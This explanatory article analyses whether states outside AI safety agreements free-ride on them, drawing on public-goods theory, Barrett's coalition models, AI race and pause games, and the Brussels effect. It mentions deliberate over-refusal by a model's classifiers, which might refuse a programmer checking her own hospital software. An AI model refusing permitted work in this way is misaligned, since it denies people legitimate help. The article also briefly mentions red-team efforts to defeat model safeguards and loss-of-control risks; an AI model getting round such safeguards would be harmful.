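# Do states outside AI safety agreements free-ride on them, and when do they join?

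## What it means to stay outside an AI agreement and benefit from it

In international agreements on AI safety, governments undertake to test, secure or limit AI systems, or to share the work of making them safer. States outside an agreement can also benefit from it. To satisfy one government, a company may make its model harder to misuse and then sell the same model everywhere. When researchers publish a way of detecting a dangerous fault, anyone can read it. Economists call it free-riding when someone takes such a benefit and chooses to leave the cost to others. Scholars and governments disagree about whether the word fits the states outside today's AI agreements, and about what would lead those states to join. By December 2026 no broad treaty bound states on the safety of the most capable AI systems. Real cases are therefore scarce, and the evidence comes from economic theory, treaties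 in other fields and partial agreements on AI.

Suppose a middle-income state has signed no AI agreement, and its tax authority and health ministry use a foreign company's language model to draft letters and sort case files. The company trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons. Before release, a government institute in the company's home country tried to break those refusals and reported the gaps it found. The outside state's government did none of this work. It bears some of the cost of the company's safeguards by paying for the service, but it pays nothing towards the institute, which another country's taxpayers fund. The testing it benefits from is also limited. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that researchers generally regard model evaluation as an immature science, and they cite the United Kingdom's AI Security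 Institute, which has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Whether the state is free-riding depends on whether one means the benefit of the company's safeguards or of the institute's testing, and on why the state stayed out.

### Public goods, excludable benefits and free-riding

A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's use does not reduce for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues sort goods by these two properties in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. An oil reserve has neither property, because its owner can keep others out and the oil one person burns is gone for everyone else. Anyone can catch ocean fish, but each catch leaves fewer for others. A satellite network can serve another user without reducing service to the rest, but its operator can refuse service. A stable climate has both properties and is therefore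 a public good, since no government can deny it to another country or use it up.

The satellite network is an excludable benefit, which its providers can withhold from states that do not join. Advanced chips, paid access to a company's model and entry to a large market are also excludable.

States outside an agreement can share some benefits of AI safety work but can be excluded from others. Blomquist and colleagues argue that the knowledge it produces often behaves like a public good, partly because researchers commonly release open preprints and open-source code, while the computing power, money and specialists needed to produce it are scarce and easy to withhold. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes using this division to recruit members. A joint research body, the Safety Project, would publish its safety findings for international use, and member states could own,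 or license cheaply, its other commercially valuable innovations.

In practice, safety work is not always separate from work that makes AI more capable. According to Blomquist and colleagues, test protocols, incident procedures, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content can be kept separate from the race for more powerful systems. But research on making advanced systems pursue their intended aims, or on supervising systems that outperform their supervisors, tends to make AI more capable as well. A government that sees a strategic advantage in such a method has a reason to keep it secret, and if it does, states outside the agreement cannot benefit from the method.

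The hypothetical state receives both excludable and non-excludable benefits. Its ministries' use of the model is excludable because the company could close their accounts at any time. The foreign institute's published work is non-excludable because it stays available whether or not the state signs an agreement.

Free-riding means benefiting from something others pay for while choosing not to share the cost. Suppose one unit of safety work costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of five states. Together they gain 20 for the 10 spent, but a state that pays alone gets back 4 and loses 6. So each state would rather another paid, and if all of them reason this way, the work never happens. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same incentive in AI, where every actor gains when others invest in safety and prefers that they bear the expense. It also warns that a country may sign a safety agreement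 and secretly carry on through classified programmes or private companies. Members can therefore free-ride too, and membership does not reliably show which states are contributing.

### Outsiders who are not free-riders

A state free-rides only if it chooses to leave the burden to others, and some states outside an agreement have not made that choice. A government may lack the engineers, laboratory and regulator it would need to comply. It might sign willingly and then be unable to do what it promised.

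A government may also be outside an agreement because it was never invited to negotiate. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, produced a convention on AI in 2024. The website of Alain Berset, the Council's Secretary General, lists the negotiators as those 46 states, the European Union and eleven other states, including the United States, Japan, Mexico and Australia. The list doesn't include China, India or any African government. If a state took no part in the negotiations, the lack of its signature is weak evidence that it is unwilling to contribute.

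A government may also stay out because it judges the terms harmful. Blomquist and colleagues note that developing countries may see safety requirements as a threat to AI-driven growth, much as they once feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industry. That earlier dispute led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" in the United Nations climate convention, under which all states share a duty but do not owe the same effort. Critics of climate governance went further and objected to uniform obligations for a problem that a few rich countries had mostly created. A government that takes this view of AI rules thinks the members are asking it to bear the burden of a danger they created, so it does not think it owes them anything for any benefit it gets from their agreement.

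Governments stay outside an AI agreement for different reasons, so different changes would persuade them to join. Money and training might bring in a state that cannot comply, an invitation might bring in one that never received one, and a rewritten text might bring in one that objects to the terms. To bring in a free-rider, members would have to make the benefit depend on joining or make joining less burdensome. A government's stated reason is unreliable evidence of which group it belongs to, because one that saves money by staying out has an incentive to claim that it lacks resources or objects on principle. Its behavior after someone removes the obstacle it cited is better evidence.

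### Sum, best effort and weakest link

How much an outsider matters depends on how separate efforts combine into a shared good. Economists long assumed that they simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules are common and important. Write x₁, x₂, … xₙ for the efforts of n states and X for the amount of the good that all of them enjoy. Then:

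- under the sum rule, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ;
- under the best-shot rule, X = max(x₁, …, xₙ);
- under the weakest-link rule, X = min(x₁, …, xₙ).

Three states might make efforts of 6, 3 and 0, with the last staying outside the agreement. The level of the shared good is 9 if it depends on the sum of their efforts, 6 if it depends on the best effort and 0 if it depends on the weakest. The outsider does nothing in each case, but the result ranges from a small loss to the disappearance of the good.

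Shared monitoring of AI incidents follows the sum rule fairly closely. Governments report failures and misuse to a common pool, and each report makes the pool a little more useful. An outsider that reads the published warnings but reports nothing is a free-rider, and the larger its AI industry, the more serious the gap it leaves in the records. Blomquist and colleagues also apply this rule to the joint development of safety assessment standards, which they compare with the control of ozone-destroying chemicals. They also describe "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. An outsider that attracts these developers does more harm than one that merely contributes nothing, because it undoes some of the members' work.

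A published safety method follows the best-shot rule. Once one laboratory has found a reliable way to verify that a system stays within set limits, a weaker method from elsewhere adds nothing. In the example, the state at 3 could double its effort and X would stay at 6. Outsiders who use the method put no burden on its inventors, so free-riding is easy and, when small states do it, nearly harmless. The risk is that the few states able to make the best effort will each wait for another to do the work. AI Impacts (2016) applied a classification by the economist Scott Barrett and put the technical problem of making a superintelligent system safe in this class. It expected that if governments led development, some country would make a substantial attempt at the problem alone, unless a race between states pushed caution aside. The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if it has a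 member, here a state, with the means and the motive to supply a good whatever the others do.

Containing a dangerous capability follows the weakest-link rule. Suppose several countries can build a model that gives real help in making a pathogen. If one country lets its copy leak, everyone is exposed, however well the others guard theirs. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to disease surveillance, where an outbreak in one unwatched place can cross every border. "Free-riding" is a bad description of the careless outsider, because its leak also ends the containment it would have benefited from.

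The incentive to free-ride differs in the same way. In theory, free-riding should be least tempting under the weakest-link rule, where a state that slackens also lowers its own protection, and most tempting under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, using experiments in which players moved one after another, and the results strongly confirmed it. They also found that people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts. These findings offer some reassurance about containment, but the players were not governments, and a government that cannot secure its laboratories, or does not believe in the danger, will lower the common level of protection even if it is not tempted to free-ride on others' efforts.

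Barrett's own scheme, which AI Impacts reproduces, has two further classes. Mutual restraint covers goods that states provide by refraining from something, such as testing nuclear weapons. Containment partly belongs in this class, since one way to contain a capability is not to build it. Coordination covers common standards, which states tend to keep once enough others have adopted them. Barrett considers enforcement a problem for sums and mutual restraint, and usually for weakest-link goods, but not normally for best efforts. He also notes that weakest-link goods sometimes need shared financing. This is directly relevant to an outsider that cannot afford to comply, since threatening it would not provide the money for a secure laboratory.

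### What joining consists of

Signing is the weakest of the formal ways a state can commit to an agreement. A government that signs a treaty requiring ratification shows that it intends to be bound, and it accepts the obligations later, by ratifying. North Macedonia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in May 2026 but still had to complete a legal analysis and adjust its national law, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. The European Union signed the same convention on 5 September 2024 and ratified it about twenty months later, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In between, the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

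Through accession, a state formally becomes a party to an agreement that already exists. Kazakhstan acceded to a European convention on mutual assistance in criminal matters on 5 November 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). A state can also follow an agreement's rules in its own law or practice without becoming a party, which is adoption without joining. A count of members does not include states that do this.

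Strictly speaking, every state that had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention was still an outsider in December 2026, because the convention could not yet have been in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, the European Union's. The Council's list of changes for November, in a copy from late that month, has no entry for the convention. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect at least three months after that.

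| Instrument | Date | Legal force in December 2026 | Safety duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | September 2024 | Treaty, not yet in force | Limited: reliability and risk management, as part of human-rights protection |
| AI summit declarations | From 2023 | Political statements, not binding | Shared aims, no enforceable duty |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | Binding EU law, not a treaty | Yes: providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks |
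| Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on AI and its supply chains | December 2025 | Political declaration, not a treaty | None on testing models; it concerns supply chains |
| WAICO, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, begun in Shanghai on China's initiative | July 2026 | International organisation; binding force on members unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The convention covers AI safety only in part. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article in a Cambridge University Press journal, lists reliability and risk management among the convention's principles. But the convention's text (Council of Europe, 2024) excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly does not apply to research on systems not yet available for use. Much of the work on dangerous capabilities happens in those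 areas. The EU AI Act goes further and, as Scholefield and colleagues explain, singles out general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of the total computation used in training. A foreign government cannot join the Act as it would a treaty, but the Act's rules can affect companies that sell into the Union.

Scholefield and colleagues judge that many existing initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. This weakens the charge of free-riding against today's outsiders, because members of a non-binding declaration take on few burdens that an outsider could avoid. The invented state benefits from what a company and a foreign institute did, and both might have done it without an international agreement. The charge would be stronger against states outside a future treaty that obliged its members to pay for testing or hold back profitable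 systems.

There are four competing views of what outsiders are doing. The first is that they free-ride, which keeps agreements small. The second is that many of them follow foreign safety standards anyway, because they buy products from companies that build to the rules of large markets. The third is that they are waiting until access to chips, models or customers depends on membership. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies create that condition by opening their markets only to AI services that meet verifiable safety standards. The fourth is that outsiders are refusing terms they did not write. These views differ on whether open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, leave an outsider any reason to join. They also differ on what brought outsiders into earlier international regimes, and on whether retaliation (penalizing a state for what it has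 done) and reciprocity (restraint or openness that depends on the other side's) draw states in or drive them away.

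## The view that outsiders free-ride and agreements stay small

The economist Scott Barrett gave the best-known formal statement of the pessimistic view of outsiders. No one can force a sovereign state to keep a treaty, so an agreement lasts only if each member prefers staying in to leaving. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) models this with two different games and concludes from both that when many countries share an environmental resource, a treaty can do little to improve on what they would do without one. The argument applies to AI only to the extent that safety work has the same structure, in which one state bears the burden and every state benefits.

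### Two conditions for a stable agreement

A stable coalition has to pass two tests. The FAO, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, has published them in words: no signatory wishes to withdraw, and no non-signatory wishes to accede. To put them in symbols, let k be the number of members, M(k) the gain of each member and O(k) the gain of each outsider. Then:

- no member wants to leave if M(k) ≥ O(k − 1);
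- no outsider wants to join if O(k) ≥ M(k + 1).

A state deciding whether to leave or join an agreement compares what it gains now with what it would gain after switching, when the agreement would have one member fewer or one more. A member's decision to leave depends heavily on whether the remaining members would keep the agreement going or find that, with so few of them, its benefits no longer outweigh its burdens.

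### Twenty states and one safety measure

In a hypothetical group of twenty equal states, each can adopt a safety measure. Adopting it subtracts 3.5 from the adopter's payoff and adds 1 to every state's payoff, including the adopter's. A state that adopts alone gets 1 − 3.5 = −2.5, so nobody adopts, and all twenty stay at 0. If all twenty adopted, each would gain 20 − 3.5 = 16.5.

Some of the states can now form a coalition and do whatever is best for its members as a group. In a coalition of three, each member would get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 from adopting the measure, so the three would not adopt it. A coalition of four would adopt it, because each member gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. Each of the sixteen outsiders then gets 4 without adopting the measure.

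If one of the four leaves, the other three abandon the measure and everyone gets 0. A member would lose 0.5 by leaving, so it stays. A fifth state gets 4 by staying outside and would get only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 by joining, so it stays out. The coalition of four therefore meets both conditions.

Larger coalitions are unstable. In a coalition of twelve, each member gets 8.5. A member who leaves gets 11, because the other eleven still gain 7.5 each by carrying on. The leaver saves 3.5 and loses only 1, and this remains true until four members are left. The twenty states could agree that the treaty lapses as soon as anyone leaves, so that each would get 16.5 by staying and 0 by leaving. But a state thinking of leaving knows that the other nineteen could still get 15.5 each by ignoring that clause. Barrett's second game, in which the states meet repeatedly, rules out threats that the members would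 later prefer to renegotiate.

The four members produce a total gain of 66, a fifth of the 330 that full cooperation would bring, and 64 of the 66 goes to outsiders. The coalition would still have four members if there were 200 states instead of twenty, because its size is the ratio of the cost to the benefit, here 3.5 to 1, rounded up. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, analysed a linear game of this kind and proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. The maximum number depends on the problem, and can be fewer than three or as high as 200 or more.

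A more valuable measure attracts fewer members. If each adoption gave every state 2 instead of 1, just two states could gain by adopting the measure together, so the stable coalition would shrink to two and achieve a tenth of the possible gain. If each adoption gave only 0.2, eighteen states would join, but full cooperation among all twenty would be worth just 10 in total. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, reached the same result in a different way and called it depressing. Only stiff penalties deter free-riding where cooperation would bring the largest gains, and such penalties are often not credible because they also hurt the states that impose them.

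Yet some treaties have very wide membership, and Barrett himself put the number of multilateral agreements at close to 200. He answered that full membership can hide free-riding. Governments that negotiate by consensus may all sign and then each provide too little, because they could not have enforced anything more demanding. AI declarations look like this. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes governments that all profess support for "responsible AI" while arms-race language leads them to postpone or dilute concrete limits. But a weak text alone is poor evidence of free-riding, because governments that doubt the danger or don't yet know what to require would write the same one.

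### Who pays for AI safety and who benefits

Among AI safety duties, Barrett's model fits restraint best. When a state stops its companies from training a more capable system, it alone gives up the income and any military use, but every state shares the lower risk of an accident. The model fits government evaluations and compliance less well. The taxpayers who fund evaluations also get a better-tested product, and companies can pass some of the cost of compliance on to customers in outside states.

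Blomquist and colleagues expect too little investment in safety at every level. A company bears the whole cost of a precaution but cannot capture most of the benefit, so markets supply too little safety. Governments and research institutions may also hold back because they know they can use what others produce. Blomquist and colleagues base this argument on economic theory and on parallels with climate change and the supply of medical goods during the COVID-19 pandemic, rather than on figures for AI safety spending.

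They also describe a government that hesitates to spend on safety because it fears that its rivals will put the same resources into offensive AI or economic advantage. This motive differs from free-riding, although both can lead to the same underinvestment. Verification could ease the fear by showing the government that its rivals are paying for safety, but it might do nothing about free-riders, who are content as long as others pay.

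Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling AI safety a public good could do harm. If everyone expects companies to give away their safety advances, companies have less reason to fund them. Treating safety as the whole world's duty may also obscure the responsibility of the few states and developers that create most of the risk.

The overlap between safety work and capability work, called the "safety-capability paradox", complicates the free-riding argument further. For example, interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can improve oversight and also make more powerful applications possible. A state that gains capability from its safety research has a selfish reason to do the research, so it is less likely to wait for others. The same overlap lets developers present capability work as safety work, a practice known as "safety-washing".

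Safety research is hard to separate from capability research. Blomquist and colleagues use interpretability as an example of the overlap, but later list interpretability tools among the work that governments can credibly separate from capability. If a treaty required members to share safety research but let them keep capability research private, they would be likely to dispute such cases.

### How outsiders can weaken an agreement

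In the twenty-state example, outsiders benefit from the agreement and do no damage. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence, expects outsiders to do a good deal of damage. In its account, companies outside the agreement avoid the cost of compliance and undercut companies inside it, and the companies losing business then lobby their governments not to join. Banned research can also move abroad, since a member state could secretly work with a non-member whose territory nobody inspects. Suspicion of this would weaken trust among the members.

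Researchers can move too. The team thinks so few people can advance the most capable systems that a few emigrants could transform a programme elsewhere. Better chips and algorithms developed outside the agreement could also reduce the computing power a dangerous system needs, so smaller and less visible facilities would be enough.

Members have to monitor even harmless outsiders, which is costly. According to the team, this burden is heaviest at the start, when there are many states to monitor and few members to share the work, and it weighs most on small countries with little intelligence capacity of their own. Suppose that, in the worked example, monitoring each outsider costs 0.2 and the members split the total equally. Four members monitoring sixteen outsiders would pay 0.8 each, more than the 0.5 that each gains, so the coalition would collapse. Five members would pay 0.6 each out of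 a gain of 1.5, so their agreement could survive, but a sixth state would still stay out. Monitoring costs therefore raise the number of states that must join together at the start, without making free-riding less attractive.

Barrett distinguishes free-riding from leakage, in which members' restraint causes non-members to do more of the restricted activity. Leakage makes acting alone less effective, but it can also give members a reason of their own to carry out threatened trade penalties.

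These effects on AI are predictions, and the team offers no measurements of how many companies or researchers would move. It raises these effects as objections to its own proposed treaty and then answers them. It believes a partial coalition could still work if the members controlled the supply of advanced chips.

### Changing the assumptions

The twenty states in the example are equal, but AI capability is concentrated. Suppose instead that two of the twenty build nearly all the most capable systems. If either of them holds back, it loses 12 and every state gains 9. Neither would hold back alone, since it would end up at −3. If both hold back, each gains 18 − 12 = 6, and neither leaves, because the other would then stop holding back too and both would return to 0. The eighteen outsiders free-ride, gaining 18 each without holding back, but the agreement between the two still removes nearly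 all the danger. An agreement's effect therefore depends on how much of the risk its members control, rather than on how many members it has.

The drawback of concentration is that either of the two leading states can prevent the agreement by refusing to join. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is based on this judgement. Its notes describe the United States and China as the preeminent AI powers and conclude that no agreement would be viable without both.

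The result also changes when safety work mainly protects the state that does it. Suppose, in the example with equal states, that adopting the measure gives the adopter 4 and every other state 1. The adopter's own benefit now exceeds the cost of 3.5, so all twenty states adopt without a treaty. A government that secures its own power grid against AI-assisted attacks may be in this position. If the adopter's own benefit is 3, just below the cost, no state adopts alone and the stable coalition has only two members. But an outsider would lose only 0.5 by joining, compared with 2.5 in the original example, so a small inducement would bring it in. The arithmetic is the same if the private benefit is extra capability.

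Barrett finds that payments between states have almost no effect by themselves on what an enforceable agreement can achieve. When a fifth state joins the coalition of four, it loses 2.5 and the four members together gain 4, so they could pay it 2.5 and still come out ahead. If the four were bound never to leave, they could go on to pay all sixteen outsiders to join. Each of the four would pay 10 in total and be left with 6.5 instead of 0.5. But nothing binds them, so once the fifth state has joined, any of the original four can leave, stop paying and collect 4, since the four that remain would still find the measure worthwhile. Paying poor states to act therefore leaves the problem of getting rich states to pay.

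The example also assumes that every state can see what the others do. The coalition of four holds together because if one member leaves, the other three notice and stop adopting the measure. If a member secretly fails to adopt it, the others carry on and that member gets 3 instead of 0.5. Barrett argues that a treaty able to deter states from leaving will also deter cheating, since the worst a cheat can do is behave like a non-member. This holds only if cheating is visible, and hidden AI programmes may not be. States may also disagree about the size of the danger. A member that values each adoption at 0.5 rather than 1 believes it is losing 1.5 in the coalition of four, and it will leave even if it is wrong about the danger.

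Finally, the example has only one good, and it follows the sum rule. Under the weakest-link rule, a state would get 16.5 by joining and 0 by staying out, so an agreement of all twenty would be stable, but each state would need confidence that the other nineteen would act. A real treaty would probably cover several goods, and it could tie safety duties to excludable benefits such as chips.

### Formal models of AI races and pauses

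Several recent models of AI competition have only two players, usually the United States and China. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two equal countries with the same information racing to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects risk. The country that develops it first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the other has a probability x, below one half, of finishing first.

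Acceleration is the better choice whatever the rival does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the left side is 2. When c is 1, a country facing a cautious rival raises its expected payoff from 6 to 7 by accelerating. Both therefore accelerate and end up with 5 each, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, accelerating against a cautious rival lowers the payoff from 6 to 5, so mutual caution is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, so the countries have to trust each other to reach the better result.

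Here, a larger benefit to the country in second place (B) narrows the gap between winning and losing, so there is less reason to race. In Barrett's model, the benefits that reach outsiders keep them out, as in the twenty-state example. Sharing the gains from advanced AI could therefore calm a race between two leading countries, but sharing the gains from safety work gives smaller states no reason to join an agreement.

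*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two rival states, one ahead of the other, that each decide whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. Depending on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be, both may pause, both may race, or both may prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other. In the fourth possible outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

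Their formulas show how that last case arises. Suppose the winner takes everything, there is little uncertainty about the technology, and the leader would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader then pauses even against a racing rival once it believes a catastrophe would be about as bad as a safe victory would be good. The laggard joins the pause only once it believes a catastrophe would be about 3.7 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If both believe it would be twice as bad, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up. The laggard exploits the leader's restraint to take the lead, which does more damage than free-riding on the leader's safety research.

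Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about losing control has risen since 2023, which would make a joint pause more likely. Their evidence is mostly expert statements, opinion polls and new government institutes, and none of it measures how a government weighs catastrophe against victory. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

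In other work too, cooperation depends on fear of catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race is a trust dilemma, because states that want above all to survive should prefer mutual restraint. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a single round in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring both the most growth. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse and loss of control. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a two-bloc agreement is more stable when it limits how much a state can improve its chance of winning by defecting first.

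None of these two-player models includes a small state that uses tested products and contributes nothing. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) allows any number of participants, mainly AI laboratories. In its model, a follower receives a share of the value without making the leader's initial investment, but suffers the same damage if the system fails. Roussel and colleagues leave the case of more than two states to future work, but expect that extra players would make a pause rational under a narrower range of conditions.

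Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO countries and China have accepted a limit on the computing power used to train AI, and considers what some weaker states that stay out could do to the agreement. In his representative case for withdrawal, an outsider that was far behind obtains enough chips to train a system at the limit and starts building a data centre. The members need time to respond before it catches up. Finke notes that the fastest construction of such a facility so far took about four months, and recommends the same notice period for withdrawal. The MIRI team's agreement would keep a departing member bound for twelve months while it helped to neutralise its own chip clusters. Finke's shorter period makes joining less risky for a state worried about outsiders, but it would also let a member that simply wants to race leave sooner.

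## The view that foreign safety standards reach outsiders through the market

In the twenty-state example, each outsider gains 4 and gives nothing in return. Real outsiders, however, help pay for safeguards when they buy foreign products, and they put up with restrictions that other governments and companies chose. On this view, they are followers more than free-riders. The view is most persuasive for states that buy their AI from abroad and explains much less about states that build their own.

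### Four routes to an outsider

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards before the launch. Customers in states that had signed no AI agreement got the same protection as customers in the United States, with the same drawbacks. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless.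 The model might therefore refuse to help a programmer in a non-signatory state check her own hospital's software for weaknesses, and her government had no say in how strict the classifiers were.

An outsider gives up less control when it relies on published research. In January 2025 the UK institute published the *International AI Safety Report*, to which 33 countries contributed, and any government can read it free. A government that uses it needs specialists to apply the findings and has to accept other people's choice of research questions, but it can ignore whatever doesn't suit it. Test results are harder to reuse than methods. Scholefield and colleagues report that changing the wording of a test's prompts can change a system's score considerably. They also cite the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect,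 but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A chatbot that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon, so a small government that reads of a high score may not know whether to restrict the model.

Foreign institutes also test models that people use everywhere. By early 2025 the UK, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies. If one of them finds a fault and the developer fixes it before release, outsiders benefit without paying for the testing. But outsiders don't choose which dangers the institute looks for, and they have no right to see the results or to object to a release.

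Copying a foreign law costs a country much more than relying on the market to bring in foreign standards, but it leaves the country with more control. The legislature avoids some of the drafting and the country gains a regulator it can direct, but that regulator needs staff, and local companies have to comply. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) expects that following the EU's AI rules may require Guatemala to invest substantially in technology, staff and legal alignment. A copied law may also suit the country badly. In *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, Almada argues that the Act's spread is hindered by its reliance on institutions particular to the EU and by the European political compromises it reflects. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports similar worries among critics, who point to different social norms and economies and to weaker capacity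 for enforcement in developing countries.

Higher prices and refused requests weaken the charge of free-riding without removing it. Suppose that, in the twenty-state example, they reduce each outsider's gain by 1. An outsider still gains 3, while each of the four members gains 0.5. If a member's burden of 3.5 already includes that 1, an outsider would lose 1.5 by joining, compared with 2.5 for a pure free-rider. Such an outsider would still prefer to stay out, but a smaller inducement would bring it in.

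### How the Brussels effect works

In 2012, the legal scholar Anu Bradford described the "Brussels effect", in which the EU can change what large companies do in other countries without negotiating with anyone, because few of them can afford to leave its market. The main example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. According to *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (Mok, 2025), many multinational companies extended their European privacy practices to other parts of the world, and many governments passed laws modelled on the regulation.

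The effect is *de facto* when companies apply EU rules in countries that don't require them, and *de jure* when other states write rules influenced by the EU's into their own law. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes both from a law that applies abroad by its own terms. The AI Act also applies abroad in this way. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), companies outside the Union must comply if the results of their AI systems affect people in it. The Act therefore binds a Guatemalan company that sells hiring software in Spain. The de facto effect begins when the company sells the same version at home, where no law requires it. The company may then want its local competitors to bear the same costs. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* predicts that such companies will lobby their government for the same standards. If the government adopted them, the de facto effect would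 become a de jure one.

A company that complies with a foreign safety standard will apply it everywhere if doing so costs less than maintaining a separate version for other markets. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year, 30 of it in the EU. Complying with the EU's rules costs 8, less than the 30 it would lose by leaving, so it stays. Selling only the compliant product would drive away customers worth 3 outside the EU, while maintaining a second, less restricted version for them would cost 5. The developer keeps 100 − 8 − 3 = 89 with one product and 100 − 8 − 5 = 87 with two, so it sells the compliant product everywhere. If a second version cost only 1, the developer would keep 91 by maintaining both, and customers outside the EU would get the less restricted one.

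### The forecast of 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether this would happen with AI. They set out five conditions that make the de facto effect more likely:

- the EU market is large, and a few multinational companies serve most of it;
- the EU's rules are stricter than other countries' in at least some respects;
- the EU has the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish breaches;
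- customers and suppliers don't leave when compliance raises the price or lowers the quality;
- maintaining separate versions costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

They tentatively concluded that both forms of the effect were likely for parts of the EU's regime. The AI Act was then only a proposal, and its main duties fell on "high-risk" systems, an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They expected companies to sell compliant medical devices and some compliant worker-management systems outside the EU. They were more doubtful about credit scoring and various government uses, where markets are more regional. The effect is therefore less likely to reach a customer such as a ministry in an outside state that buys software for sorting welfare claims.

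The proposal set no special duties for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the effect might reach these models because of "early forking" if developers could not comply without changing them fundamentally. A company that has to change a basic feature early in development must then maintain two technical systems, which is expensive. The European Commission estimated that compliance for high-risk systems would cost 6–10% of the investment in developing a system, which it called a theoretical maximum. The estimate in a study it had commissioned was up to 17%.

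Siegmann and Anderljung saw four ways the EU's law itself might spread. Governments may copy rules they expect to work or have seen work. The EU may promote its rules in international bodies, such as the standards organisation ISO. Companies that already comply may lobby for the same rules at home. The EU may also reward countries that imitate its rules, for example through trade terms. Siegmann and Anderljung thought copying was more likely in China than in the United States, because China had already chosen to adopt many laws inspired by the EU's.

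Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, however, predicted in a paper that the Act would have a global impact but a limited Brussels effect. He debated Anderljung in a panel discussion published by interface, a European think tank. Almada also expects the Act to be influential, though perhaps less so than the GDPR.

### What had happened by late 2026

Unlike the proposal, the final Act covers general-purpose models. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that providers of these models can follow to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The signatures fit the forecast about market size, since American companies accepted European terms that they could have fought. They do not show that a user in Brazil or Kenya got a safer model, because a developer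 can sign the code and still sell a different model elsewhere. Several of these companies already had their own safety policies, so it is hard to tell how much the code changed their practices.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, impose fines and restrict the model's sale in the EU, wherever the provider is based. Outsiders benefit if the developer responds by fixing the model for everyone, but they keep the faulty version if it withdraws the model only from the EU. After a few months of enforcement, it is too early to tell which response will be usual.

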